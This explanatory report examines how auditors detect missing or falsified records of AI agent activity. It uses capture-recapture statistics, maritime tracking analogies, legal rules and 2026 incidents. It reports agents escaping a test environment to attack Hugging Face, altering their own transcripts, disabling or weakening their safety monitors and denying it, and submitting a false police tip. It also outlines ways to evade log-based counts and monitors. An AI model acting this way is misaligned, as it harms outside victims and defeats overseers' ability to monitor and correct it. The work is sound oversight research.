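Independence means an odds ratio of 1. If the true odds ratio is 3, the example has 40 unseen actions instead of 13. The auditor can't determine the odds ratio from the three known counts, so they have to argue from how the logs work.

This method can badly underestimate the number of missing requests. At Larkmoor, 9,396 requests appear in both the traces and the gateway log, 16 only in the gateway log and 4 only in the traces. The formula therefore estimates that 16 × 4 / 9,396 requests are missing from both, which is less than 0.01. The estimate would be almost the same if a shared collector had lost 500 requests from both logs.

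The method also cannot help with the blank trace on day 11 by itself. There is no telemetry for those hours, so no action can appear in both lists, and the formula divides by zero.

### A live test with real losses

Theodoro ran five studies of capture-recapture on agent logs and reports finding no earlier use of the method for this purpose. In the fifth and most realistic study, two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents. The programs did not share a numbering system. One sent its tool calls through a gateway, while the other contacted the tools directly. Each action left up to three records: a report from the program, a line in the receiver's access log, and a trace in the end state. A separate ledger, which the estimator never used, held the true count.

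Each run replayed 24 sessions in about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. In the main condition, Theodoro killed the two relays that carried the telemetry and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Every logging component kept its default settings, and no code dropped records deliberately. The programs' reports missed an average of 19% of the actions on each route, the access logs missed 30%, and 6.8% of all actions were in no record. Runs without an outage lost no records.

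Theodoro's estimate treats the two kinds of telemetry as one list and the end state as the other, so its central figure comes from the same formula as the example above. The 95% interval around it contains every total N whose log-likelihood, a measure of how well N fits the records, is within

½ × φ × 3.84

of the best-fitting total. The factor φ is 1 when sessions differ only by chance and rises when some lose far more records than others. This widens the interval when losses come in blocks.

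The interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro analysed. The table compares this with other ways of counting the same runs.

| Method | Runs whose interval held the true count, of 277 | Median error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and end state | 269 | 3.9 |
| Sequence numbers on the surviving telemetry | 34 | 14.3 |
| Every distinct action in any record, taken as the total | 2 | 22.0 |
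| Two telemetry logs, without the end state | 10 | 50.7 |
| The agent's own trace, taken as complete | 0 | 62.0 |

The end state made the estimate more accurate. One outage hit both telemetry logs, so they lost many of the same actions. Over all 277 runs, about 17% of actions were missing from both logs, roughly three times what independent losses would produce. The outage didn't affect the end state, which showed 59.6% of the actions missing from both logs and 60.4% of the others. Applying the formula to the combined counts gives 9,223 × 30,323 / 46,294, or about 6,040 unseen actions, compared with a true number of 6,252.

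That agreement is close only on average. In the middle half of runs, the odds ratio needed to make the estimate exact ranged from 0.83 to 1.29. After seeing the results, Theodoro tried an interval that allows any odds ratio from 1 to 1.5. It contained the true count in 271 runs and was on average about a quarter wider than the original. An auditor could also present an estimate using this range of odds ratios, which gives 13 to 20 unseen actions in the earlier example.

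Theodoro had planned 300 runs in this condition but excluded 23 because they broke rules fixed in advance, mostly about timing. If all 23 count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, which is too close to Theodoro's 90% threshold to show that the method meets it. However, the exclusions do not appear to have favored the method. Most of the exclusions across the whole study happened when the laptop running the tests went to sleep or was low on battery. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left full records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them.

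The runs also reused the same recorded sessions, which is a less obvious weakness. The 216 sessions were split into three groups of 72, and each session appeared in about a third of its group's runs, so the 277 runs provide less evidence than 277 independent tests would. Theodoro could not measure the effect of this overlap precisely enough to rule out a true success rate below 90%. However, Theodoro had registered a prediction that the method would miss the bar, which makes it less likely that the result came from choices biased toward success.

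### When a sequence counter does better

The sequence-number method did poorly in the live test partly because it relied on a guess about how many records came after the last number that arrived, and because it didn't use the end state. Heartbeats like those in Kekatos and colleagues' design could have shown how many records came after that number.

Theodoro's simulations give a fairer comparison. Theodoro took complete logs from live agents handling back-office tickets, removed entries in different ways and checked how often each method's interval contained the true count. In these simulations, the counter numbered actions at the gateway.

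| How records went missing | Capture-recapture | Sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, at random | 95% | 94% |
| 20% more often if the end state could not show the action | 25% | 95% |
| In blocks of 12 actions | 57% | 0% |
| At a rate that all three logs of a session shared | 19% | 48% |
| At random, and 5% of actions bypassed the gateway | 93% | 0.2% |

When records went missing one at a time, the counter worked better than capture-recapture because its intervals were about a third narrower. Its estimate also doesn't depend on what kind of action each missing number stood for. But only capture-recapture could use the other records to find signs of actions that had bypassed the gateway.

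This suggests using both. If Larkmoor's gateway numbers show 40 missing requests and the other records imply 200 missing actions, the auditor should look for a route around the gateway.

### Failures that give no warning

In the simulations capture-recapture often failed without returning an error or an obviously strange result. Theodoro traced the failures to four causes.

Inexact matching made the intervals less reliable. When Theodoro matched records by what the action did instead of by an identifier, the interval contained the true count in 89.3% of simulations on the back-office tickets and 40.1% on a set of infrastructure tasks. With exact identifiers, both figures were about 95%. Agents often do the same thing twice, so matching by effect can pair a telemetry record of one action with an end-state record of the other. In the worked example, ten such false pairs would raise the overlap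 to 160 and leave 90 and 10 actions that appear in only one source. The estimate of unseen actions would fall from 13 to about 6, and the total from 283 to 266.

Duplicate and invented records do even more damage. The success rate was 9.4% when 5% of the lines in all three logs were duplicates, and zero when 5% were forgeries. Duplicates can also occur without tampering. In Shaw's tests of Oathpost, 65 calls left both a stored decision and a gap marker after the system's in-memory store crashed, because the agent's side had stopped waiting before the decision arrived. An auditor who added decisions to gap markers would count those calls twice. Stored decisions for calls that never ran also add false entries. Thirty of them in the example's telemetry would raise the estimated total from 283 to 317.

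The second kind of failure occurred when the agent acted through a route that no log itemises. Theodoro gave the agent a batch tool that runs a script containing many operations, and the telemetry recorded each script as a single call. Theodoro expected the agent to use the tool for 5 to 30% of its actions, but the agent used it for 86%, and the interval's success rate fell to 75.9%. A second model used the tool for 97% of its actions, and the rate fell to 20%. The intervals became much wider, from about 39 actions to 334 with the first model, but an auditor would recognise this as a warning only with a normal case for comparison.

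Losses can also depend on the action. The formula assumes that the end state shows the same share of lost actions as of recorded ones. Theodoro tested what happens when this is false by dropping more of the operations that leave nothing in the end state from the logs. The success rate fell to 64.7% with a tenth more loss on those operations and to 18.7% with a fifth more, while the intervals hardly widened. At four-fifths more it recovered to 90.7%, but only because the average interval grew from 39 actions to about 1,900. A moderate bias is therefore more dangerous than a large one, because the estimate still looks precise.

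The fourth cause was loss in blocks, as when a collector goes down. When the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, an interval built for isolated losses contained the true count in 55.9% of simulations. Allowing for differences between sessions, as in the live test, raised that rate to 95.2% but made the interval two and a half to three times as wide. When all three logs of a session shared one loss rate, even the wider interval contained the true count only 49.5% of the time on back-office tickets and 17.4% on infrastructure tasks.

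A related problem arises when an outage hits mostly early actions. Agents often overwrite their early work, so the end state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% of those from the last fifth. The live test may have avoided this problem because Theodoro spread the sessions' starting times over 100 seconds, so each outage hit a mixture of early and late actions. If Larkmoor starts all 200 agents at 09:00 and the collector fails at 09:05, nearly all the lost actions will be early ones. By Theodoro's arithmetic, losing only the first fifth of every session would make the estimate about a third too low.

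### Six conditions, and who could break them

Theodoro uses these results to derive six conditions for relying on the estimate. An auditor has to check them by reviewing how the logs work, because the estimate does not show when a condition fails. The right-hand column is inferred from the conditions, and Theodoro did not test it.

| Condition | What somebody hiding activity could do |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter of every action is available. If there is one, the auditor should read it instead. | Withhold the counter, so that the auditor has to rely on an estimate |
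| Records of the same action carry an exact shared identifier. | Reuse or forge identifiers, if their own software writes them |
| At least two logs list each action on every route, and no log loses a batch as a unit. | Use a route that no log covers, or put many actions in one script |
| One record is of a different kind, such as the end state. | Undo changes before anyone records the end state, or edit that record too |
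| That record shows the actions the other logs lost as often as it shows the rest. | Omit exactly the actions that leave no lasting effect |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks. | Very little, because the auditor chooses the calculation |

The fifth condition is the hardest to justify when the operator is dishonest. Someone who edits a log chooses which actions to remove and will prefer those that the end state doesn't show, whereas a crashed relay drops everything that passes through it. Theodoro's simulations suggest that even a modest preference of this kind can ruin the estimate.

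Nobody tried to hide anything in the live test. It also used a single set-up, which one author built, and replayed sessions from two families of models. In an earlier study, Theodoro told an agent how the count worked and asked it to make the count too low. In 11 of 23 sessions the agent avoided the batch tool entirely, which if anything made its actions easier to count, and it never found a new way around the logs. The agent was a weak opponent and, unlike a company, didn't control the logging software.

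Suppose Larkmoor's staff had an agent take 30 more actions in the worked example and removed them from the telemetry. If the actions left nothing in the end state, all three counts would stay the same, and the auditor would still estimate 13 unseen actions when the true number was 43. If the actions left lasting effects, the number found only in the end state would rise from 20 to 50, and the estimate of unseen actions would rise from 13 to 33. That estimate would be too high, because the auditor can see the 30 actions in the end state. But the auditor would have 50 specific changes that no telemetry explains, and could ask Larkmoor about each of them.

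## Concealment that leaves no gap, and how known incidents came to light

Deleting records can leave counts that don't match. Someone who expects an auditor to look for missing records can avoid this by making sure a record always arrives, even if it is false.

### False identities and positions at sea

A captain who knows that inspectors look for gaps in transmission has a reason to leave the transponder on and broadcast a false position or another ship's identity number, which researchers call AIS spoofing. A method that looks only for gaps will find nothing suspicious about such a vessel, because every expected report arrives. In Ford and colleagues' ranking, it would appear less suspicious than an honest vessel with gaps caused by a faulty antenna.

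In *Identifying Behaviours Indicative of Illegal Fishing Activities in Automatic Identification System Data*, Zhou, Davies and colleagues (2025) had to remove false and faulty identities before they could study ships around Southeast Asia. Their satellite data from February 2020 covered about 8% of the Earth's surface and contained 34,759 identity numbers. They dropped impossible numbers, such as 0, numbers broadcast with more than one ship type, and numbers whose positions implied that several ships were using them. If one number appears in two places 300 nautical miles apart within an hour, a single ship would have had to average at least 300 knots, so either two ships share the number or at least one position is false.

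Of the 24,771 identities that included a ship type, 20,421 had a valid and consistent one. The remaining 18% include honest mistakes as well as lies. Zhou and colleagues also cite a finding that 49% of the destinations in AIS messages are obviously false. But the destination is a free-text field that a crew can forget to update, so a wrong entry is poor evidence of an attempt to hide. Neither figure is an estimate of how common spoofing is.

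These checks find contradictions, so they work best against careless spoofing. A ship that broadcasts a smooth, plausible track 50 miles from its real one would pass all of them. But a radar image taken at the right moment would show no ship at the broadcast position and a ship with no matching broadcast at the real one. Paolo and colleagues' matching method would probably count that ship as untracked, even though its transponder never stopped transmitting.

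A ship's movements can also contradict what it reports about itself. Zhou and colleagues ignored reported destinations and worked out each ship's voyages from its positions near ports. They then trained classifiers on 4,558 ships to recognise a ship's type from the ports it visited, so that they could identify ships that report no type. The same method could flag a ship that reports itself as cargo but moves between ports like a trawler. It would work less well for fishing vessels, which matter most here. They made up 13.4% of the ships with a reliable type but only 2.2% of those with a usable voyage, partly because some may not have visited a port all month.

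### False entries, unlogged routes and mislabelled jobs

The closest counterpart in an agent log is a false entry that arrives on time with the correct sequence number but misdescribes what the agent did. Dai and colleagues could expose such entries because they compared the contents of their outside ledger with the harness's record.

An action taken through an unlogged route leaves no entry, like an undeclared chip or a boat without a transponder. The auditor can find the action only through its effects or through a record kept for another purpose.

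A mislabelled job hides compute without leaving a gap in the records. Suppose the 800 accelerators at Larkmoor with no recorded job on day 11 were training a model. If somebody had entered those six hours in the schedule as a hardware test, there would be no gap, and the account would look better because the residual would fall from 300,000 chip-hours to 295,200. If Larkmoor labelled the whole residual as idle time, the account would balance perfectly. That should make an auditor curious, because large clusters normally lose some time that nobody records properly.

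An auditor could adapt the maritime check for impossible speeds to these records. The schedule might assign the same accelerator to two jobs that each need all of it. A log might show an agent finishing a two-hour test in three seconds, or a job labelled as customer service might have received no customer requests. As at sea, many of these contradictions would be mistakes, and a carefully falsified record would contain none.

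Agents have also altered records of their own work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Those transcripts come from the best-documented AI incident of 2026, which is also a good test of gap analysis. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through the server that supplied their software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents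 joined the attack.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted the alerts from the company's security systems, and that several alerts together exposed the intrusion. The agents first obtained secrets from the company's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but it didn't know whose they were.

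OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the same pattern of activity since May. OpenAI describes these signals in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, which staff traced to agents using the package server | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
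| 5 July | The package server had crashed under the agents' traffic, and somebody or something had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the server, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of access rights on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

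The alert on 19 July was about a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI found its agents' role in the earlier break-in only after the agents had moved on to another target. That was nine days after the breach began and about eight weeks after staff had first seen an agent using a message board.

The link came from comparing OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records, and neither company needed to find a missing log entry. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

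### Why a gap test would probably have missed it

Most of what the agents did was on record. METR worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning and actions. The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Auditors use the same check to find entries missing from a company's books.

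METR concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, that estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even at the low end of that range, the great majority of the activity had left a record that somebody could have read.

Most of the transcripts had small gaps in the record of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers sometimes reset. A test that flagged every incomplete transcript would have flagged most of the agents in the attack, but it would not have helped much, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and those that took no part presumably had similar resets. The auditor would have had a long list of gaps with a common technical cause and no reason to connect them with Hugging Face.

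Time gaps would have been even harder to test. METR's original transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so an auditor using them could not have calculated how long an agent went without a recorded action. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times.

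The server crash on 4 July is the closest the case comes to gap detection. It set off an alarm, and staff who came to repair the server found evidence of a break-in. The outage was useful because it made people look at records that already existed. However, it came eight days after the agents had gained administrator access, and only because their own traffic had overloaded the server. Agents that generated less traffic might not have caused a crash.

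Some activity was missing from the main records. METR and OpenAI found that agents had exchanged files through outside services, and those exchanges could not appear in the copy of the message board. The agents had administrator access to the package server by 19 July, one day before OpenAI made that copy. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting or changing a message and considers it unlikely that any did, but it can't rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The comparison with Hugging Face's findings gave investigators some protection against tampering, because the two companies had started from separate evidence.

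### Activity that somebody logged but nobody read

OpenAI mostly had difficulty reading its records and acting on them, which is not the problem gap analysis addresses. If the log contains the action, looking for missing entries adds little. The auditor needs a way to search the log and people who will respond to what it contains.

Many of the transcripts METR studied were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days on site. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on experiments. The AI agents also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and a search for altered transcripts missed several that the investigators found in other ways.

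After the incident, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and METR found that they did not seem interested in disguising that reasoning. But OpenAI had already studied the incident when it made this claim, and a replay of one known attack can't show how often the system raises false alarms or whether it would catch agents that reason less openly.

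Staff also have to act on an alert. On 27 June the monitoring worked and staff correctly traced the scanning to the agents, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. This change may matter as much as the new monitor, because staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a test.

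### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents disabled or weakened the systems meant to catch their misbehaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents later denied it. Zorz's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agents interfered with the systems during routine coding work, for reasons that remain unknown.

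If a monitor normally sends heartbeats, as in the Agent Status Protocol, gap analysis would help detect that an agent had switched it off completely. The agent's denial would count for little, because the evidence would come from a program outside its control. But the monitor itself has to send the heartbeats, because heartbeats from the machine it runs on may continue after the monitor has stopped.

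A weakened monitor is harder to detect because it can keep sending heartbeats while failing to report the actions it should. An hour without an alert might mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor no longer detects bad behaviour. An auditor can distinguish between the two by planting harmless test actions that should set off an alert. If the monitor normally catches 90% of them and the misses are independent, it will miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times (0.1³). The test actions give the monitor an expected reporting rate, which it otherwise lacks.

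OpenAI is adding automatic probes of this general kind to its research systems to check regularly whether its controls still work. Such probes should come at times the agents can't predict and look like ordinary activity. Otherwise an agent could weaken the monitor for everything except the tests, and the auditor would still see a normal detection rate.

A protected history of the monitor's settings would be more direct, provided that it records such changes, which Copilot Studio's log failed to do.

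### What Anthropic found in stored transcripts

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during security tests. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

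All four cases came from tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave them real access. Anthropic says in its assessment that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

A search for gaps would have found nothing unusual if the transcripts were complete. The sign of trouble was a record that should not have existed, since an isolated environment should have no outside connections. An auditor can test for this without reading the transcripts. If Larkmoor declares that a group of test machines has no internet access, the gateway's log should contain no entries from them, and even one needs explaining. This test works only if no connection can bypass the gateway.

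*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since added, which looks for models that are trying to escape a test or have unexpectedly gained internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated monitors also searched transcripts of recent internal tests. They found no escape from Anthropic's own isolated environment to anything off limits, but found several faulty set-ups that models had used, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere. The search could cover only what the transcripts recorded.

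### The false police tip

Some harmful actions don't require a break-in. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

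The police had a record of the tip from the time they received it, but it came through a website that invites tips from the public, so they had no obvious reason to treat it as strange. Anthropic could name the model, the date and the task, so it presumably had a record too. Neither side needed a better way to find missing entries. The model was supposed to fill in webpages, and the number and timing of its actions would not have distinguished the tip from the rest.

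An auditor could have found it by looking at where the actions went. A model probably submits few enough forms to police forces, hospitals or courts in a month for a person to check them. The log would need to record where each form was sent and enough of its content to show what the model claimed.

### Incidents that nobody has found

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A larger, better documented collection would help, but it could still include only incidents that somebody had noticed.

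The published cases are a poor guide to how much AI activity goes unlogged. In the attack on Hugging Face and the cases from Anthropic's transcripts, investigators relied heavily on stored records to establish what the agents had done, so they would have been much less likely to find an action that left no record.

Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in a year, and logs contain the important actions in half of them. If investigators find 40% of the logged incidents and 2% of the unlogged ones, they will publish 20 logged cases and one unlogged case. A reader of those 21 reports would conclude that logs capture about 95% of incidents, when the true share is 50%.

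The detection rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A company could estimate its own by staging harmless actions in both logged and unlogged channels, much as it could stage gaps to test a classifier. If its monitoring staff found 18 of 20 logged actions but only one of 20 unlogged actions, the company would know that its incident reports are poor evidence about unlogged actions.

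## What an auditor may conclude from a gap

Published incidents are little help in judging an unexplained gap, so an auditor has to decide what the gap alone justifies. The gap may be a reason to inspect, evidence for a finding, or a breach of a rule in itself.

An auditor needs the least proof to justify an inspection, because a wrong guess only wastes a visit. Welch and colleagues mostly propose this use. They suggest running their model on new data to predict where crews will switch off AIS, then sending patrol ships or aircraft there. They would also combine the predictions with information on risky ports to choose which vessels to inspect under the Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty on checking foreign fishing vessels in port.

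A finding against a particular crew or company needs more evidence than a gap. The trawler *Oyang 77* switched off its tracking transponder nine times, which was consistent with Argentina's charge of illegal fishing but could not have proved it.

If a rule requires the record, the auditor only has to establish that it was due and nobody made it, not what happened during the gap.

### When silence breaks a rule at sea

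According to IMO, the international rule requires AIS on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on other voyages, and all passenger ships. These ships must keep AIS on at all times, except where international agreements, rules or standards protect navigational information.

The EU has a stricter rule for its own fishing vessels. Article 10 of its Control Regulation, in the amended text on EUR-Lex, requires vessels over 15 m long to keep AIS in continuous operation. The master may switch it off only if they judge that the crew's safety or security is in imminent danger. They must then report the switch-off and the reason to the flag state and, where relevant, the coastal state, and restart AIS as soon as the danger is over.

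An inspector on land can hardly dispute a captain's judgement that pirates were near, but can easily check whether a report arrived. If no report arrived, the crew has not met the conditions of the exception. The inspector still has to show that the transponder was off, because satellites can miss a ship that is transmitting.

The rules for VMS trackers deal with faults more directly. The table compares the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since 10 January 2026, with WCPFC's *CMM 2014-02 9a VMS SSPs 5.4*. WCPFC is the commission that manages tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific.

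| | EU fishing vessels | High seas of the western and central Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the procedure | The master notices the failure, gets an error notice, or hears from the monitoring centre, which must make contact after 12 hours without data | The commission misses two scheduled positions in a row and cannot restore the signal |
| Positions sent by hand | At least every 4 hours | Every 6 hours |
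| Limit on carrying on | Once in port, the vessel may leave only when the authorities confirm that the tracker works, with exceptions for repairs and delays | After 30 days the vessel must stop fishing and return to port, though its flag state may allow 15 more days in exceptional circumstances |

EU vessels normally send a position at least every two hours, according to the European Union's *EU Report on the implementation of IATTC Resolution C-23-11* (2025), so a 12-hour gap means six missed reports. From 10 July 2027, when the interval drops to 30 minutes, the same gap will mean 24.

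In the Pacific procedure, the commission's secretariat and the flag state first check whether the vessel's positions are still reaching the flag state's system. If they are, the tracker works, and the fault lies somewhere on the way to the commission.

A captain can type in any coordinates, so positions sent by hand are weaker evidence than automatic ones. EU monitoring centres must clearly distinguish the two in their databases, so an inspector can later see which positions the captain reported.

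EU rules also treat some gaps as normal. For vessels under 12 m, being out of network range does not count as a failure. These vessels may carry a device that stores its positions and sends them once it is back in range, but it must send them before the vessel enters port.

When a fishing vessel's electronic logbook fails, its master must send the catch data by other means at least every 24 hours, even with no catch on board. Like a heartbeat signal in computing, this empty report lets the authorities tell a crew that caught nothing from one that did not report.

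These rules leave some room for abuse. At ten knots, a vessel can travel 120 nautical miles in the 12 hours before the monitoring centre has to contact its captain. The flag state must check the tracker and investigate tampering only after more than three such silences in a calendar year, so a captain could go silent three times a year without triggering this requirement.

Penalties depend on what the crew did. Under Article 90 of the Control Regulation, reproduced in The Outlaw Ocean Project's *Control Regulation*, falsifying data is always a serious infringement, as is concealing or tampering with evidence relating to an investigation. Failing to send VMS data is serious only if national authorities find that it meets at least one criterion in an annex. A crew that fakes a position to avoid a gap therefore risks more than a crew that lets the gap appear.

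### What AI laws require of logs

AI law has no comparable procedure for a failed log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Annex III includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.

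The logs must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring a system after its sale and monitoring its operation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

Article 12 is mainly a rule about design. If a system can record events but a collector loses six hours of them, the loss is not clearly a violation under the article's wording. Article 19 covers logs that the system generated, so a provider who deletes them after a month has probably violated it, but a provider whose system never wrote them may not have. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary coding agent like Larkmoor's would probably not be one.

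Three American states have focused on safety plans and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a framework but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

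None of these duties appears to make an unexplained gap a violation in itself, but a gap could still involve one. California's law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to log every agent action could break the law by failing to do so. A gap can also hide an incident that the company had to report. The reporting deadline is then hard to enforce, because nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

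### Three verdicts on a claim

If no rule settles the matter, an auditor can still judge a specific claim about the missing activity. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

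Records contradict a claim of compliance if they show that at least one action it covers broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

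A log with a gap cannot by itself support a claim that no bad actions occurred, because that would require evidence about every action, including any taken during the gap. The log can still help to contradict the claim, since one bad action is enough to do so.

Larkmoor might claim that its 800 accelerators were idle from 02:00 to 08:00 on day 11. The claim is supported if meters that Larkmoor doesn't control show the racks drawing 50 to 77 kilowatts throughout, and contradicted if they show a steady draw near 300 kilowatts. If the auditor has no trustworthy reading for those racks, the claim is undecidable, however plausible Larkmoor's explanation sounds.

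### The email case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with invented records. In their example, a company says that a person approves every external email. Its document agent summarises the files in one folder and emails documents to people outside the company.

The company's statement doesn't specify a policy, period or records, so a narrower claim replaces it. The new claim is that in March 2026 the agent followed version 3 of policy P-7 whenever it emailed an attachment to someone outside the company. This policy requires a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and identify the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

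The auditor has the agent's own log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but it doesn't help check the claim about March because it records no emails.

| Email | What the auditor finds | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs match. A person approved the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the file four seconds later | Complied with P-7 |
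| tx-23 | The gateway delivered the email. The agent's log contains a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | Broke P-7 |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway's log lists four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log lists three. The server has no grant for the extra one | Undecidable |

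Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March, provided the server's log is complete. Somebody using the person's account confirmed it, but in the agent's own interface, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. The finding doesn't show what that person intended or who is legally responsible.

Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the email tx-31 was a second violation. No surviving record contains a grant for it, but the migration may have destroyed the record of a valid grant. They report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping finding. The company is answerable for losing the log even if every email complied.

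The lost hour can also affect the audit of later emails. P-7 lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in advance, so a grant approved in that hour could also cover emails sent later. A later email with no grant on record might therefore be undecidable too, for as long as such a grant could have remained valid.

The extra email has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the agent's log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If a person sent it, the missing grant is irrelevant, because the claim covers only the agent's emails. The gateway could have settled this by recording which program sent each message.

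The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but neither explains the extra email. No outsider holds an earlier hash from the chain, so the operator could also have removed an entry and rebuilt the chain.

Without tx-23, the whole claim would be undecidable until the auditor matched every March delivery to a grant. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on a real audit. They suggest testing it by deleting some entries from complete records that contain known violations, then counting how often auditors reach the right verdict and how often they wrongly declare a claim contradicted.

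### When a missing record turns up

An auditor's conclusion can change if a record arrives after the audit. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of software that detects intruders from computer logs, distinguishes conclusions based on existing records from those that depend on a record being absent or the log being complete. Under the logic it describes, a late record that only adds true information does not overturn the first kind, but it can overturn a conclusion that something never happened.

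In the email case, the finding that tx-19 complied depends on three matching records, so another record is unlikely to change it. The finding that tx-23 broke the policy depends partly on the absence of a grant. If a valid grant were found in a backup, that finding would be wrong, and so would the verdict on the whole claim. An auditor should therefore state when they treated the server's log as complete and why.

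Papers on detection software rarely state which conclusions would survive deleted, delayed or forged records. Heinzl and Nissl checked 38 papers on detectors that trace activity through a computer and found none that did. Of these papers, 28 either treated the records as trustworthy or did not consider tampering.

### Who should bear the uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues ask who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing, but leave the question open. There is a good case that the operator should, because it chooses and maintains the logging system and can usually find out what went wrong far more easily than an outsider can. A dishonest operator also benefits from the gap.

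Presuming that every gap is deliberate punishes companies for technical faults. If Larkmoor has 400 gaps in a month and four are deliberate, the presumption is wrong 396 times. It may also make the evidence worse, because an engineer whose log collector crashed would be tempted to fill the gap with plausible fake entries, which are harder to detect than a gap. Companies would also have a reason to promise fewer logs, since an auditor can't find gaps in logs that a company never promised to keep.

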